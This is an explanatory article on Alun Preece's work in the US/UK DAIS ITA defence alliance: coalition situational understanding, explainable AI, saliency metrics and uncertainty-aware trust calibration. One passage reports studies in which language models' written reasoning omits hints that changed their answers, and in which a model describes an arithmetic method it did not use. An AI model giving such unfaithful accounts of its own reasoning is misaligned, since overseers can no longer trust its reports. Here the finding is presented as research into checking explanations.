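# Alun Preece's role in the US/UK DAIS International Technology Alliance

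## The alliance, Preece's post in it and coalition situational understanding

The Distributed Analytics and Information Science International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA, or "the alliance") was a joint US/UK defence research programme that ran from September 2016 to September 2021. Its researchers studied how allied forces, each with its own sensors, software and analysts, could build a shared understanding of a fast-moving situation over poor networks. Alun Preece, Professor of Intelligent Systems at Cardiff University, was one of the four people who led the half of the programme on analysing data and understanding situations.

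### Sponsors, money and output

The US Army Research Laboratory (ARL) and the UK Ministry of Defence, through its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), sponsored the alliance. IBM led the consortium that worked with them. *Army lab announces new alliance with UK Ministry of Defence* (Brady, 2016) lists the other members as ten universities (six American and four British, including Cardiff) and three companies (Raytheon BBN Technologies, Airbus and BAE Systems).

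Government scientists had set the agenda before the consortium existed. *Distributed Analytics and Information Science* (Pham, Cirincione and colleagues, 2015) divided it into two technical areas. The first covered secure information infrastructure: networks, security policies and where in a network to place computing services. The second, "coalition distributed analytics and situational understanding", covered how people and machines interpret the information. Preece worked in the second. At the launch, he described the overall aim as trying to "turn the data centre inside out", meaning to process data close to the front line instead of sending it to distant servers (Cardiff University, *Meeting of 'big data' alliance*, 2016).

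The main part of the programme was basic research, and the sponsors committed to putting its results in the public domain. Two smaller components, one for each country, were to put those results to military, security and commercial use. Brady reports the public-domain commitment only for the basic research.

The announced funding was up to $80 million over ten years, according to Cardiff University's *International alliance on distributed analytics via artificial intelligence and machine learning*, though the University of Southampton's *DAIS ITA* page gives $100 million. AFCEA's *Solving the Hard Science For Future Coalition Forces*, which draws on an interview with Greg Cirincione, who managed the alliance for ARL, described a five-year programme with an option for five more. The alliance ran for only five years, so the $80 million ceiling covered twice the time it operated and does not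 show what the two governments spent. DAIS ITA's *Initial Program Plan* (2016) set a five-year goal of understanding the principles of a "distributed brain" made of partners' people and machines, and a ten-year goal of making a working one possible.

About 70 academic and research staff and about 36 doctoral students took part. At least eight of the students were at the Cardiff institute that Preece co-directed, according to Cardiff University's *Second phase of DAIS ITA doctoral training alliance begins* (2018). The overview of DAIS ITA's *Final Report* (2021) gives 461 external publications, and a later table gives 494: 390 conference papers, 98 journal articles and 6 patents. The lower figure is probably older, because the alliance wrote the report in September 2021 and updated it in April 2022, and the table has a column for 2022.

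A joint US/UK panel of experts reviewed the programme every year. It praised the leaders for keeping researchers focused on military problems while keeping the work basic science, a combination it called "extremely rare amongst funded programs". The praise is quoted in the programme's own final report, whose writers had good reason to choose the most favourable passage.

### Preece's post

Preece's Cardiff University staff profile, *Professor Alun Preece*, gives his title as UK Academic Technical Area Lead. Each technical area had four leaders: one from the US government, one from the UK government, one from industry and one from a university. DAIS ITA's *Biennial Program Plan, 2018* (2018) lists the leaders of the second area as Tien Pham of ARL, Gavin Pearson of Dstl, Dave Braines of IBM UK and Preece. DAIS ITA's *Biennial Program Plan, 2020* (2020) lists Lance Kaplan of ARL in Pham's place.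 Each area had one academic leader rather than one per country, and Don Towsley of the University of Massachusetts held that post in the first area.

Preece had held the same role in the preceding alliance, on network and information sciences, which by its own account ran from 2006 to 2016. *The International Technology Alliance in Network and Information Sciences* (Preece and Sieck, 2007) gives his position as principal investigator at the University of Aberdeen, and he moved to Cardiff that December. The technical area he went on to lead, on distributed information processing, dates from the older programme's second five years. He led it with Pham, Pearson and Braines, and all four continued as leaders in DAIS ITA. He also led the work at Cardiff, where seven named colleagues in computer science and engineering took part.

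All this limits how much anyone can credit to Preece alone. He held one of four seats in an area whose subject government scientists, including Pham and Pearson, had already chosen. His own contribution is easier to identify in the individual projects. He was the "champion" of the first plan's project on anticipatory situational understanding, which listed twenty other staff, and in the last plan he led a task on combining learned and rule-based AI under uncertainty. Across the programme, 81 per cent of publications were collaborations between institutions.

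### Awareness, insight and foresight

Preece's project centred on coalition situational understanding (CSU). He set out what it involves in a 2017 paper, *Cognitive Computing for Coalition Situational Understanding*, written with Federico Cerutti of Cardiff, Braines and Supriyo Chakraborty of IBM, and Mani Srivastava of the University of California, Los Angeles. The paper uses "coalition" to mean a temporary alliance of partners with a common purpose, such as several armies or the agencies responding to a major emergency. CSU is the problem such a group faces when its actions depend on building and maintaining a model of its surroundings and the events there.

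The authors took the rest of the definition from military doctrine. Situational awareness is knowing what is there. Situational understanding, in a US Army definition, is what people get by applying analysis and judgement to that awareness: how the things present relate to each other, what threatens the mission, what might help it and what information is missing. British doctrine splits the step in two:

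- comprehension (insight) = situational awareness and analysis
- understanding (foresight) = comprehension and judgement

Insight is thus an accurate picture of the present, and foresight is inference about how it may develop.

These two doctrines differ slightly. Mica Endsley's model of situational awareness has three levels: perceiving, comprehending and projecting ahead. The American definition is usually matched with the second level, while the British one reaches the third. Preece and colleagues adopt the more demanding British version, under which a system must represent time and reason about it in order to look ahead.

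An example from the alliance's first plan shows the difference. Aerial imagery shows two vehicles stopped at the same place. Software may well be able to label the vehicles, the people and the features of the site, which gives awareness. Recognising that the occupants are holding a meeting is much harder, especially if they are trying to hide it, because the imagery shows only parked vehicles and a human analyst supplies the rest from tacit knowledge. An analyst who recognises the meeting has insight, and working out what the occupants intend to do next takes foresight.

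The definition fits the two ends of this case well, but the middle less neatly. Preece and colleagues also grade problems by level, "low" for finding objects such as vehicles or buildings and "high" for judging threats, intent or anomalies. Recognising a secret meeting is a matter of insight because the meeting is happening now, but it is still a high-level problem. A problem's distance from the raw data is separate from how far in the future it lies, so a system could be good at high-level problems and poor at prediction, or the reverse.

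### The four-layer model

The 2017 paper's design for a CSU system has four layers, all of them spread across the partners:

1. **Data sources.** These are physical sensors, which produce "hard" data such as video and sound, and people, who produce "soft" data such as written reports and social media posts.
2. **Information representation.** Software learns to turn the incoming streams into entities and relationships: a vehicle, a person, the one standing beside the other. This layer also keeps a history of past observations.
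3. **Information fusion.** The system combines those entities, including ones that other partners have identified, into an estimate of the current state of the world. This is the layer that provides insight.
4. **Prediction and reasoning.** From the current state, and a model of which states can follow it, the system infers what may happen. This layer provides foresight.

(The authors are a little loose about the third layer. They equate its insight with situational awareness, which in the British formula is only one ingredient of insight.)

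Each layer passes its inferences up to the next. A classifier's label, such as "vehicle", is never wholly certain, so that uncertainty has to be passed up with it. The upper layers can use their conclusions to correct the layers below, by changing the models' settings or redirecting a sensor. They also hold an explicit vocabulary of the objects and relationships that matter to the mission. If the mission requires locating vehicles, the system can use that vocabulary to search the coalition's network for a classifier that a partner has already trained on them. People interact mainly with the upper layers, where they contribute expert knowledge and receive explanations.

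Preece and colleagues argue that no single technique can meet all the demands of coalition situational understanding (CSU). They describe any CSU problem by five attributes and match each attribute to the kinds of AI that suit it.

| Attribute | What varies | Techniques the authors assign |
|---|---|---|
| Level of understanding | Objects, or threats and intent | Machine learning with image and language processing for objects; explicit knowledge and reasoning for intent |
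| Time | Seconds and minutes, or days and weeks | Machine learning, image and speech processing, and explicit reasoning |
| Data | Hard, soft or both | Machine learning with image or language processing |
| Distribution | Several owners, several processing methods, or both | Communicating software agents, distributed machine learning and shared vocabularies |
| Human involvement | Whether people must understand the system, instruct it or both | Human-computer collaboration and explicit knowledge, with machine learning or language processing |

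The main division is between symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules and logic, and subsymbolic AI, which works by learned numerical weights. The 2017 paper proposed keeping the two as separate but connected subsystems, partly because such a system is easy to distribute and lets partners mix methods, and partly because machine learning was then weak at learning causal models of the world. It expected that this weakness might change. A single learned system could then replace the hybrid, but coalitions would still need it to be interpretable, learn from small amounts of data or human input, and run across several partners' machines. Cerutti, Alzantot and colleagues (2018), with Preece among the authors, took a firmer line, calling a single monolithic approach both unfeasible and undesirable for complex scenarios.

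The case for the design is based on the known strengths of different techniques. The initial plan included the testable hypothesis that deep learning and explicit reasoning would do better on fusion problems together than apart. The 2017 paper reports no experiment testing this, so the four layers are best read as a way of dividing up the problem.

### What a coalition adds

*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) later applied CSU to multi-domain operations, which are joint military operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Preece and Cerutti wrote the paper with Braines and Pham, and three of the four had been leaders of the technical area. They list the conditions that make such operations hard for AI: situations change quickly, there is little real data for training, the incoming data is noisy and incomplete, and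 capable adversaries use deception to defeat the algorithms.

None of these conditions requires a coalition, and according to the paper they are common in government work generally. A coalition adds divided ownership, since each partner has its own data and processing resources and its own limits on what it will share. Pham and colleagues had already described the resulting mixture of policies, levels of trust, data formats and security systems, and had contrasted it with a standing alliance such as NATO, which has permanent infrastructure. A single army can in principle retrain its own classifier or open it up for inspection, but an officer in a newly formed coalition may be relying on a partner's classifier without having seen the data it was trained on.

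Divided ownership makes the other difficulties worse. Training data is scarcer when partners cannot pool it. Networks at the front have little bandwidth, power or computing capacity, so the system cannot send everything to one centre to reconcile the partners' different accounts. Most of the users, as Pham and colleagues noted, are generalists rather than data scientists. Adversaries in multi-domain operations try to break up alliances as well as fool sensors, so they have another reason to attack whatever the partners share.

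Preece and Cerutti illustrate the problem with an imagined marketplace. Activity-recognition software monitoring the security cameras detects an outbreak of violent movement. The system retrieves recent sound from nearby acoustic sensors and finds rhythmic chanting, and the two together suggest a harmless dance ritual particular to the region. A machine might learn to recognise the dance from enough examples, but they consider the case where it has not, so the judgement depends on local cultural knowledge. The machine then brings the footage and the sound to an experienced person, who decides.

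### Augmenting the analyst

This division of labour is an instance of intelligence augmentation, the use of machines to extend human thinking and decision-making instead of replacing them, an idea that goes back to Douglas Engelbart's work of 1962. Preece and Cerutti adopt it because they expect multi-domain operations to be too fast and too large for people to handle unaided. In the scheme they borrow, machines store and process large volumes of data, while people contribute perception, creativity, social and cultural awareness and broad background knowledge. The scheme also lists "bias-free analysis" as a strength of machines, which is hard to accept for any model that learns from data, since it will pick up whatever bias the data contains.

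The 2016 plan and the 2017 paper set the goal of building systems that need less human intervention over time "without entirely replacing human involvement and oversight". The 2019 paper states the same goal without the word "entirely". None of the three specifies how much oversight should remain, or over which decisions, although one of the 2019 scenarios keeps a person in the loop for "key final decisions" when a headquarters staffed by software operates ahead of a manned one.

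The alliance's general vision left more decisions to the machine. In the plans for 2016 and 2018, the system determines whether a situation needs a human. If not, it acts automatically; if so, it recommends courses of action with their pros and cons. Human oversight would then depend on the system correctly judging when it was needed. The planners saw this difficulty, and their questions for the first five years included how a system could tell that autonomous operation was inappropriate.

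Whatever the answer, a person who shares decisions with such a system must be able to find out why it reached a result and correct it when it lacks a fact. Preece and Cerutti call these properties explainability and tellability, and they treat explainability as the basis for an analyst's confidence in a machine that belongs to someone else.

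## Who needs an explanation, and of what kind

People have wanted explanations from AI systems since the 1970s. In his sole-authored article *Asking 'why' in AI*, Preece (2018) argued that the fundamental problems are "far from new" and that parts of the earlier work offer ways to explain today's machine-learned systems.

The earlier work concerned expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning using explicit rules. In *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, Preece, Armstrong and Ashelford (2018) describe two kinds of request that people made of these systems. They asked "How?" to get a trace of the system's working, and "Why?" to get a rationale, a reason to believe the result. Developers valued the traces, which were easy to produce because the rules were explicit. Clancey (2019), who worked on the medical expert system MYCIN, recalled that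 the team used its explanations every day to refine their disease and diagnostic models.

The traces were much less useful to users. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) report in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* that subject experts did not recognise the machine's reasoning as similar to their own. Researchers then redesigned the rule bases to make the steps more familiar, but the expert-system boom was nearly over by then and few people adopted the improvement.

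The old technique does not work for a deep neural network, which has no rules to print out. Its lesson about audiences still applies, though, because an accurate trace can be useless to the person who receives it. Modern methods divide along similar lines. Some offer transparency, which is information about the model's inner workings. Others offer post-hoc explanations, which software constructs after the model has produced its output, for instance by finding similar training examples. These may not reflect how the model computed the output.

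### Six roles and an order to kill or capture

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), co-authored by Preece, defines interpretability as how far a particular person gains, and can use, the information a system provides through its explanations and transparency. The same system can therefore be more interpretable to one person than to another. The paper lists six roles people can have in relation to a system and applies them to six scenarios. In the gravest, a machine learning system helps to find and recognise the target of a military operation to kill or capture someone.

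| Role | What the person does | In the military case | What the authors think matters to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Builds or owns the system | Staff of the partners' militaries and contractors | Explanations and transparency |
| Operator | Gives it inputs and receives its outputs | Military analysts | Explanations, and transparency if it helps them ask better questions |
| Executor | Makes a decision informed by the output | The mission commander | Explanations, but seldom transparency |
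| Decision-subject | Is affected by the decision | The target, or whoever the system identifies as the target | Explanations, and sometimes transparency |
| Data-subject | Has personal data in the training set | Other people of interest and their associates | Transparency |
| Examiner | Audits or investigates the system | Tribunal jurors | Explanations and transparency |

One person can hold several roles. A driver using a navigation app, for example, is operator, executor and decision-subject at once. In the military case, different people hold these roles and want different things from an explanation.

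The analyst submits imagery, receives a possible match and needs to know which features produced it, because the commander may ask. The commander wants to make a good decision, judged by mission success, casualties and collateral damage. The jurors want to reconstruct that decision afterwards, so the system must either store its explanation or be able to regenerate it exactly. This takes substantial resources if the model has kept learning.

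The target wants to know how to avoid recognition. Tomsett and colleagues leave the resulting conflict "as an exercise for the reader", but it is fairly clear that an explanation that shows the commander why the system recognised someone also shows that person what to change. DAIS ITA's final report lists research on defending against adversaries who use explanations to develop attacks.

Explanations can also conflict with the interests of data-subjects. An analyst might find a match more convincing after seeing the most similar training images, but those images may show an associate of the target who has an interest in privacy. The authors suggest giving each role a different level of access. The system's owner would set those levels, and in a coalition the owner may be another country's contractor.

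They think transparency, which they define to cover the training data as well as the inner workings, is unlikely to matter much to an executor who does not also operate the system. They did not test this claim, and they call the whole model a first draft. The claim is probably right about inner workings and wrong about training data. A commander with minutes to decide has little use for a diagram of a neural network, and *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* cites an experiment on command-and-control decisions as evidence that more information does not necessarily improve performance. But a commander has good reason to ask whether the system learned from footage of this region, or of people who look like the target. The analyst could answer for the commander, but an analyst using a partner's classifier may not know either.

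An explanation can do very little for the target. A rejected loan applicant can use one to challenge the decision or improve their next application, but a target cannot contest an order they do not know about. Someone captured by mistake might, however, use an explanation to argue for release. Bystanders also fit the definition of decision-subjects, since the decision affects them, but the scenario lists only the target, and harm to bystanders appears only as something for the commander to weigh. An explanation can protect the target or bystanders only if the commander acts on it before the order or the tribunal acts on it afterwards.

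The six roles describe who needs an explanation, without specifying what kind. The philosopher Carlos Zednik takes up that question in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which adopts the roles and argues that a system is opaque only relative to a person who doesn't know the elements that matter for their purposes. A bank clerk entering loan applications needs to know what the input fields mean and which output to pass on. The engineer needs to know the internal variables that connect the inputs to the output. Other people may need an explanation in terms of objects, persons or intentions in the world, and a commander presumably wants this kind.

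### Four communities and the warning of another AI Winter

In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece and colleagues group people by why they want explanations, whereas the six roles group them by their relation to a particular system. Developers want to test and debug their applications. Theorists want to understand neural networks better. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and policy-makers as well as computer scientists, want fairness and accountability. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output or justifying what they did.

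Developers and theorists both count as creators in the earlier scheme, while ethicists are spread across all six roles. The user community includes operators, executors and decision-subjects, which puts the commander and the target in the same group and hides the conflict that the six roles make visible. This problem is partly acknowledged in a footnote, where decision-subjects may belong with the ethicists instead, depending on how much power they feel they have.

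The paper connects these communities to software engineering's distinction between verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification ("building the system right"), while validation checks that it meets people's needs ("building the right system"). A target-recognition system might pass verification by reaching the required accuracy on its test images, then fail validation because commanders misread its confidence scores. Preece and colleagues associate developers and theorists with verification and transparency, and users and ethicists with validation and post-hoc explanations, though they admit that this risks overgeneralising. The pairing is awkward because users would be judging the system by the kind of explanation least tied to how it works.

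An "AI Winter" is a collapse of interest and investment in AI, like the one that began in the late 1980s. *Hows and Whys* attributes that collapse to systems that often performed well technically but disappointed their users. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* warns that failing users again would be the most likely cause of another winter, and says that users are "barely represented in the literature" on explanation. No such winter has come in the eight years since. The warning also assumes that users need explanations to be satisfied, but *Hows and Whys* notes that doctors use some drugs without a clear understanding of how they work, because there is solid evidence that they are effective.

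### Three layers, applied to a marketplace

Preece and colleagues did not want to write a separate explanation for every audience. They proposed a single package, an "explanation object", that each recipient opens as far as they need. It has three layers:

- **Traceability** ties the explanation to the model's internal states, to show that the system "did the thing right". It is mainly for developers and theorists.
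- **Justification** is a post-hoc account, linked to the traceability layer, of how the meaningful features of the input relate to the output. It shows that the system "did the right thing", and is mainly for developers and users.
- **Assurance** is a further post-hoc account, linked to the justification, that refers to policies or agreed concepts. It gives users and ethicists confidence that the system does the right thing in general.

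The paper's example is a wildlife camera that labels an animal "gorilla". The first layer of explanation is a saliency map, a picture marking the pixels that mattered most. The second names the gorilla's features in those pixels. The third shows that the system does not label pictures of humans as gorillas. The links between layers are meant to stop the justification from being pure rationalisation, but the paper does not specify how to build or check them.

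Preece and Cerutti applied the layers to their marketplace example, the false alarm over a ritual dance. Traceability would identify the video and sound features that led to the alarm, including the "violent" motions. Justification would support the conclusion about what the activity means. Assurance would show that the system had considered both the harmless and the aggressive interpretation, possibly by stating its uncertainty.

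The example fits the layers imperfectly. The justification layer relies on the machine being able to work out what the activity means, but here a person recognises the dance, and the package has no place to record that person's reason for standing down. The assurance layer also falls short of its definition, because the example mentions no policy, such as a rule on when soldiers may intervene. Traceability is probably the most useful layer here, because it could show the expert that the alarm was based on movement alone.

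The scenario also assumes that a military coalition is watching and listening to civilians in a public market. In the same paper, intelligence work in cities is expected to "exploit and augment civilian infrastructure". The paper describes adding facial recognition to civilian CCTV to track high-value targets or build up "patterns of life", and using civilian number-plate recognition when targets get into vehicles. It treats all this as a problem of making sensors work together, and does not discuss consent, legal authority or how long anyone keeps the recordings. Of the six roles, the dancers are decision-subjects, and they become data-subjects if the footage goes into a training set. None of the three layers is for them. The system clears them of suspicion, but uses recordings of them from a second kind of sensor to do so.

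### Separating motion from background

The quality of the traceability layer depends on the method that produces it. For the marketplace, Preece and Cerutti cited a technique from *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019), by Hiley, Taylor, Preece and colleagues. The technique addresses a weakness of saliency maps for video. A typical activity-recognition network takes in a short stack of frames as a single block, so the map mixes what mattered for its appearance (a tennis racquet) with what mattered for its motion (the swing). The technique repeats a single frame to make a motionless clip, generates a map for that clip, and subtracts that map from the original. What remains is supposed to be the contribution of motion.

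By March 2020 several of the same researchers had rejected this approach. Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, objected that the motionless clips were unlike anything the model had seen, so the resulting explanations were "not truly faithful to the model and therefore cannot be trusted". Their replacement, selective relevance, works in four steps:

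1. Generate an ordinary saliency map for every frame of the clip.
2. Measure how sharply the relevance of each point changes from one frame to the next, using an edge-detection filter that runs along the time axis.
3. Keep only the points where the change exceeds a threshold, which was four standard deviations in the tests.
4. Display the original relevance at those points and blank out the rest.

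The filter runs on the relevance map, not on the video. A passing car changes many pixels, but if the model doesn't use them, their relevance stays near zero throughout and the filter removes the car.

The researchers tried the method on 1,010 videos of human activities, with a model that was 74 per cent accurate. They measured the share of points marked relevant that lay where something was moving. Selective relevance raised that share from 28 to 41 per cent for deep Taylor decomposition, from 28 to 36 per cent for GradCAM and from 43 to 46 per cent for Guided GradCAM (three standard ways of making saliency maps). It added no more than about a millisecond per clip. With deep Taylor decomposition and GradCAM, around 90 per cent of what the model relied on also appeared to be stable over time, and so was probably background. If a violence detector behaved like that, an analyst would want to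 know that its alarm was based more on the setting than on the movement.

These figures show that the maps pick out motion, but not that the model used it, because nobody has a correct map to compare against. A fourth method, Guided Backpropagation, scored highest, at 47 per cent, without any filtering. Hiley and colleagues suspected that this method represented the model poorly, because its maps overlapped with those of the two main alternatives by less than 3 per cent. They also found that filtering often left the GradCAM and Guided GradCAM maps blank in most frames.

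### Testing the metrics

Without a correct map, researchers estimate fidelity, meaning how well a map agrees with the way the model works, by interfering with the image. If the map is right, altering the pixels it ranks highest should quickly reduce the model's confidence. One common metric adds up the falls in confidence as more pixels change:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum, for k = 1 to L, of [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], averaged over all images

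Here f is the model's confidence in its original answer, x₀ is the untouched image, xₖ is the image with k pixels altered, and L is the total number altered. A good map should score high when the most relevant pixels are altered first and low when the least relevant are altered first. Another metric, faithfulness, alters pixels one at a time and measures how well each pixel's relevance correlates with the resulting fall in confidence.

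In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne, Preece and colleagues asked whether such metrics give consistent results. They borrowed their method from psychological testing, treating each image as an examiner who ranks the saliency methods. They tested four saliency methods on one image classifier, using 10,000 test images. As a baseline, they added an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a picture without using the model.

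The metrics did badly. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which saliency method came top. Altering pixels in order from least relevant to most relevant reversed the ranking and placed the edge detector among the best. The edge detector's map has no connection to the model, so a metric that rewards it is clearly measuring something other than fidelity.

The researchers measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means every image ranks the methods identically, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the values here ranged from 0.04 to 0.48. So even if one method performs best on average, analysts have little assurance that it gives the best map for the particular image they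 are viewing.

Tomsett and colleagues cautioned that they had tested only one model and task, and had shown only that the metrics can be unreliable. The alliance's final report concluded, less cautiously, that "current metrics are highly unreliable", although it also put the work at readiness level 1, the stage of initial experiments. Tests of the saliency methods themselves have had similar problems. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) recounts that Guided Backpropagation failed a well-known set of checks from 2018 and then passed a reformulated version.

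### What people prefer, and what the model did

Asking people which explanations they prefer avoids the need for a fidelity metric. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles did this for the alliance, without Preece, in *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020). They showed online workers pairs of explanations for the same output and asked which was better. They collected 4,970 valid responses from 455 people, covering six explanation methods and four kinds of data.

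People clearly preferred explanation by example, which shows the training items that the network represents most similarly to the new one, for three of the four types of data. They chose it in 89.6 per cent of the comparisons that included it for images, 84.8 per cent for heart traces and 70.9 per cent for audio. For text they preferred LIME, a method that highlights influential words, choosing it in 70.4 per cent. The result agrees with *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, which had recommended examples for users and ethicists two years earlier. Data-subjects have less reason to welcome the method, because the examples may be their own records.

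However, a reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, objected that the study measured which explanations people agree with rather than how good the explanations are. An example that looks familiar can make a wrong output seem right. Reviewers also questioned asking non-experts to judge explanations of heart traces.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment that tested understanding instead. The researchers used networks for which they had a good idea whether the picture or a caption printed on it mattered more. They showed 50 people saliency maps and asked them which it was. People answered correctly 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

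Language models raise the same problem in a new form, because they can write fluent explanations of their own answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Newer models have since replaced all three, but a written explanation is still an output of the model, and readers need separate tools to check it against the computation.

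## Calibrating trust through explanation and uncertainty

Analysts in the field rarely have time to check an AI system's explanation against the computation behind it, but they still have to decide how far to rely on the output. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way for AI systems to help them decide. Its eight authors include all four people who then led the alliance's second technical area. The article is a perspective piece and reports no experiment with users.

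### The argument

The article distinguishes between trust, trustworthiness and calibration, which people often confuse. A person's trust level is how far they believe a system's outputs are correct or useful for the task. The system's trustworthiness is how far it deserves that belief. Calibration means adjusting trust to match trustworthiness, which sometimes means trusting the system less. An explanation that persuades an analyst to accept a wrong identification raises trust but makes calibration worse.

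Much research has measured only how much people trust a system, although more trust is better only if the system deserves it. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a weak correlation, about 0.2, between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it.

The argument for rapid calibration has five premises:

1. A person and an AI system can do better together than either does alone, provided that the person has a good mental model of what the system can and cannot do.
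2. People usually build that model through use. They learn the system's "error boundary", which separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong.
3. Coalition analysts may have no chance to learn it, because they meet unfamiliar services, often a partner's, working on data unlike the training data.
4. Every decision carries high stakes, so analysts must set their trust quickly and separately for each case.
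5. To do so they need to know what the system has learned, which an explanation can show, and what it does not know, which an estimate of uncertainty can show.

Tomsett and colleagues conclude that AI services should provide both explanations and information about their uncertainty. They treat this as a communication problem and borrow Harold Lasswell's 1948 formula: who says what, in what form, to whom and with what effect. Their proposal covers the "what". They leave for later research which form is best and how it should vary with the user and the circumstances.

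The third premise is the most convincing, and it distinguishes the coalition case. The argument depends most on the fifth, which has the least support. Calibration plausibly depends on knowing a system's capabilities and reliability, but it is a further assumption that an explanation of one output conveys those capabilities, or that a busy analyst can take in both signals in time. The article does not specify how fast "rapid" is.

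### Two camouflaged vehicles

In the article's example, an analyst assesses enemy activity using a forward camera and a neural network that distinguishes two kinds of enemy vehicle. The network classifies one vehicle, and the explanation shows that it focused on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy uses several patterns and does not reserve any for one kind of vehicle, so the classification may be wrong.

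Another vehicle then appears in a pattern absent from the training images. The network outputs high epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of knowledge, so the analyst disregards its label.

A warning of uncertainty would probably not have caught the first mistake, because the training data included that camouflage and the network was unlikely to classify the image as unfamiliar. In the second case, an explanation without a warning could mislead, because the network has learned nothing about images like this one and the features the explanation highlights may be meaningless.

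The explanation works in the first case only because the analyst knows something about enemy paintwork that the network's builders may not have known. Someone without that knowledge might think it sensible for the network to look at camouflage, and trust the label more. Neither signal identifies the vehicle. The first label could still be right, and the analyst has to check it by other means.

The warning about the second vehicle also comes without a reason. A new pattern, a new type of vehicle or a noisy image could have caused it. Tomsett and colleagues noted that few researchers had tried to explain the causes of uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a later experiment in which some participants who received such explanations said they used them to "judge when to trust the system less".

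The paper calls its example "somewhat contrived and overly simplified". The example also assumes that the explanation is accurate, which the saliency methods of the time could not guarantee. The paper acknowledges this problem and points to research on networks that are interpretable by design.

### Turning evidence into uncertainty

An ordinary classifier cannot easily give the second warning. Its last step, softmax, converts the network's outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, so the classifier must divide its confidence among the known classes even when the image belongs to none of them. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced softmax. The alliance's sponsors funded the work, but Preece was not an author.

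Their network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which can be zero but not negative. With K classes and evidence eₖ for class k:

- S = K + the sum of all the eₖ
- belief in class k = eₖ / S
- uncertainty = K / S
- expected probability of class k = (eₖ + 1) / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. The formulas are based on a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. With no evidence, every set is equally likely, and the distribution narrows as evidence accumulates.

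The following numbers are illustrative and describe a classifier with two classes of vehicle:

| Evidence for each class | S | Belief in each class | Uncertainty | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 10 | 0.80 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| (50, 50) | 102 | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The last two rows give the same probability for opposite reasons. With (0, 0) the network has no evidence about the image, as with the new camouflage. With (50, 50) it has plenty of evidence, evenly split, as it might for a familiar vehicle half hidden behind a wall. The uncertainty in the second case is aleatoric, and more training images of the same kind would not remove it. A display that showed only "50 per cent" would hide this difference from the analyst, who should look for a better view of the half-hidden vehicle but stop relying on the classifier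 for the one in new camouflage.

Training rewards the network for giving the correct class a high and stable probability. A separate penalty pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero. Sensoy and colleagues phased in this penalty over the first ten rounds of training so that the network would not settle too early on predictions of total uncertainty.

They tested the method by rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network labelled it a 2 at 60 to 100 degrees and a 5 at 110 to 130, with high confidence. The evidential network became markedly less certain after about 50 degrees. They also trained networks on digits and tested them on letters, then trained others on five categories of photograph and tested them on five new ones. In both tests the evidential network showed more uncertainty about the unfamiliar images than the competing networks. On ordinary digits it was almost as accurate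 as the softmax network, scoring 99.3 per cent against 99.4.

These tests are easier than the vehicle example, since a letter differs more from a digit than a repainted truck does from the same truck in its old colours. The penalty also applies only to training images. In the tests, the network tended to assign little evidence to unfamiliar images, but its training does not guarantee this. A later version was also trained on artificial unfamiliar images, which made training more complicated.

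Tomsett and colleagues found that when a system has little relevant data, its estimate of epistemic uncertainty depends largely on prior assumptions, and the correct value is hard to define. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) concludes, on both theoretical and experimental grounds, that these methods do not represent it faithfully. The estimates may still be useful for ranking images from familiar to unfamiliar, but an analyst should not treat an uncertainty of 0.2 as a measurement.

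### Discounting a partner's report

The beliefs and uncertainty in these formulas also form an "opinion" in subjective logic, a system for reasoning with incomplete evidence. An opinion about a claim such as "this vehicle is class 1" consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Much of the method's appeal for coalitions comes from subjective logic's rules for combining opinions from sources that deserve different amounts of trust.

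Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, give the standard rule for discounting a source. If t is the analyst's belief that the source is reliable:

- new belief = t × old belief
- new disbelief = t × old disbelief
- new uncertainty = 1 − t + (t × old uncertainty)

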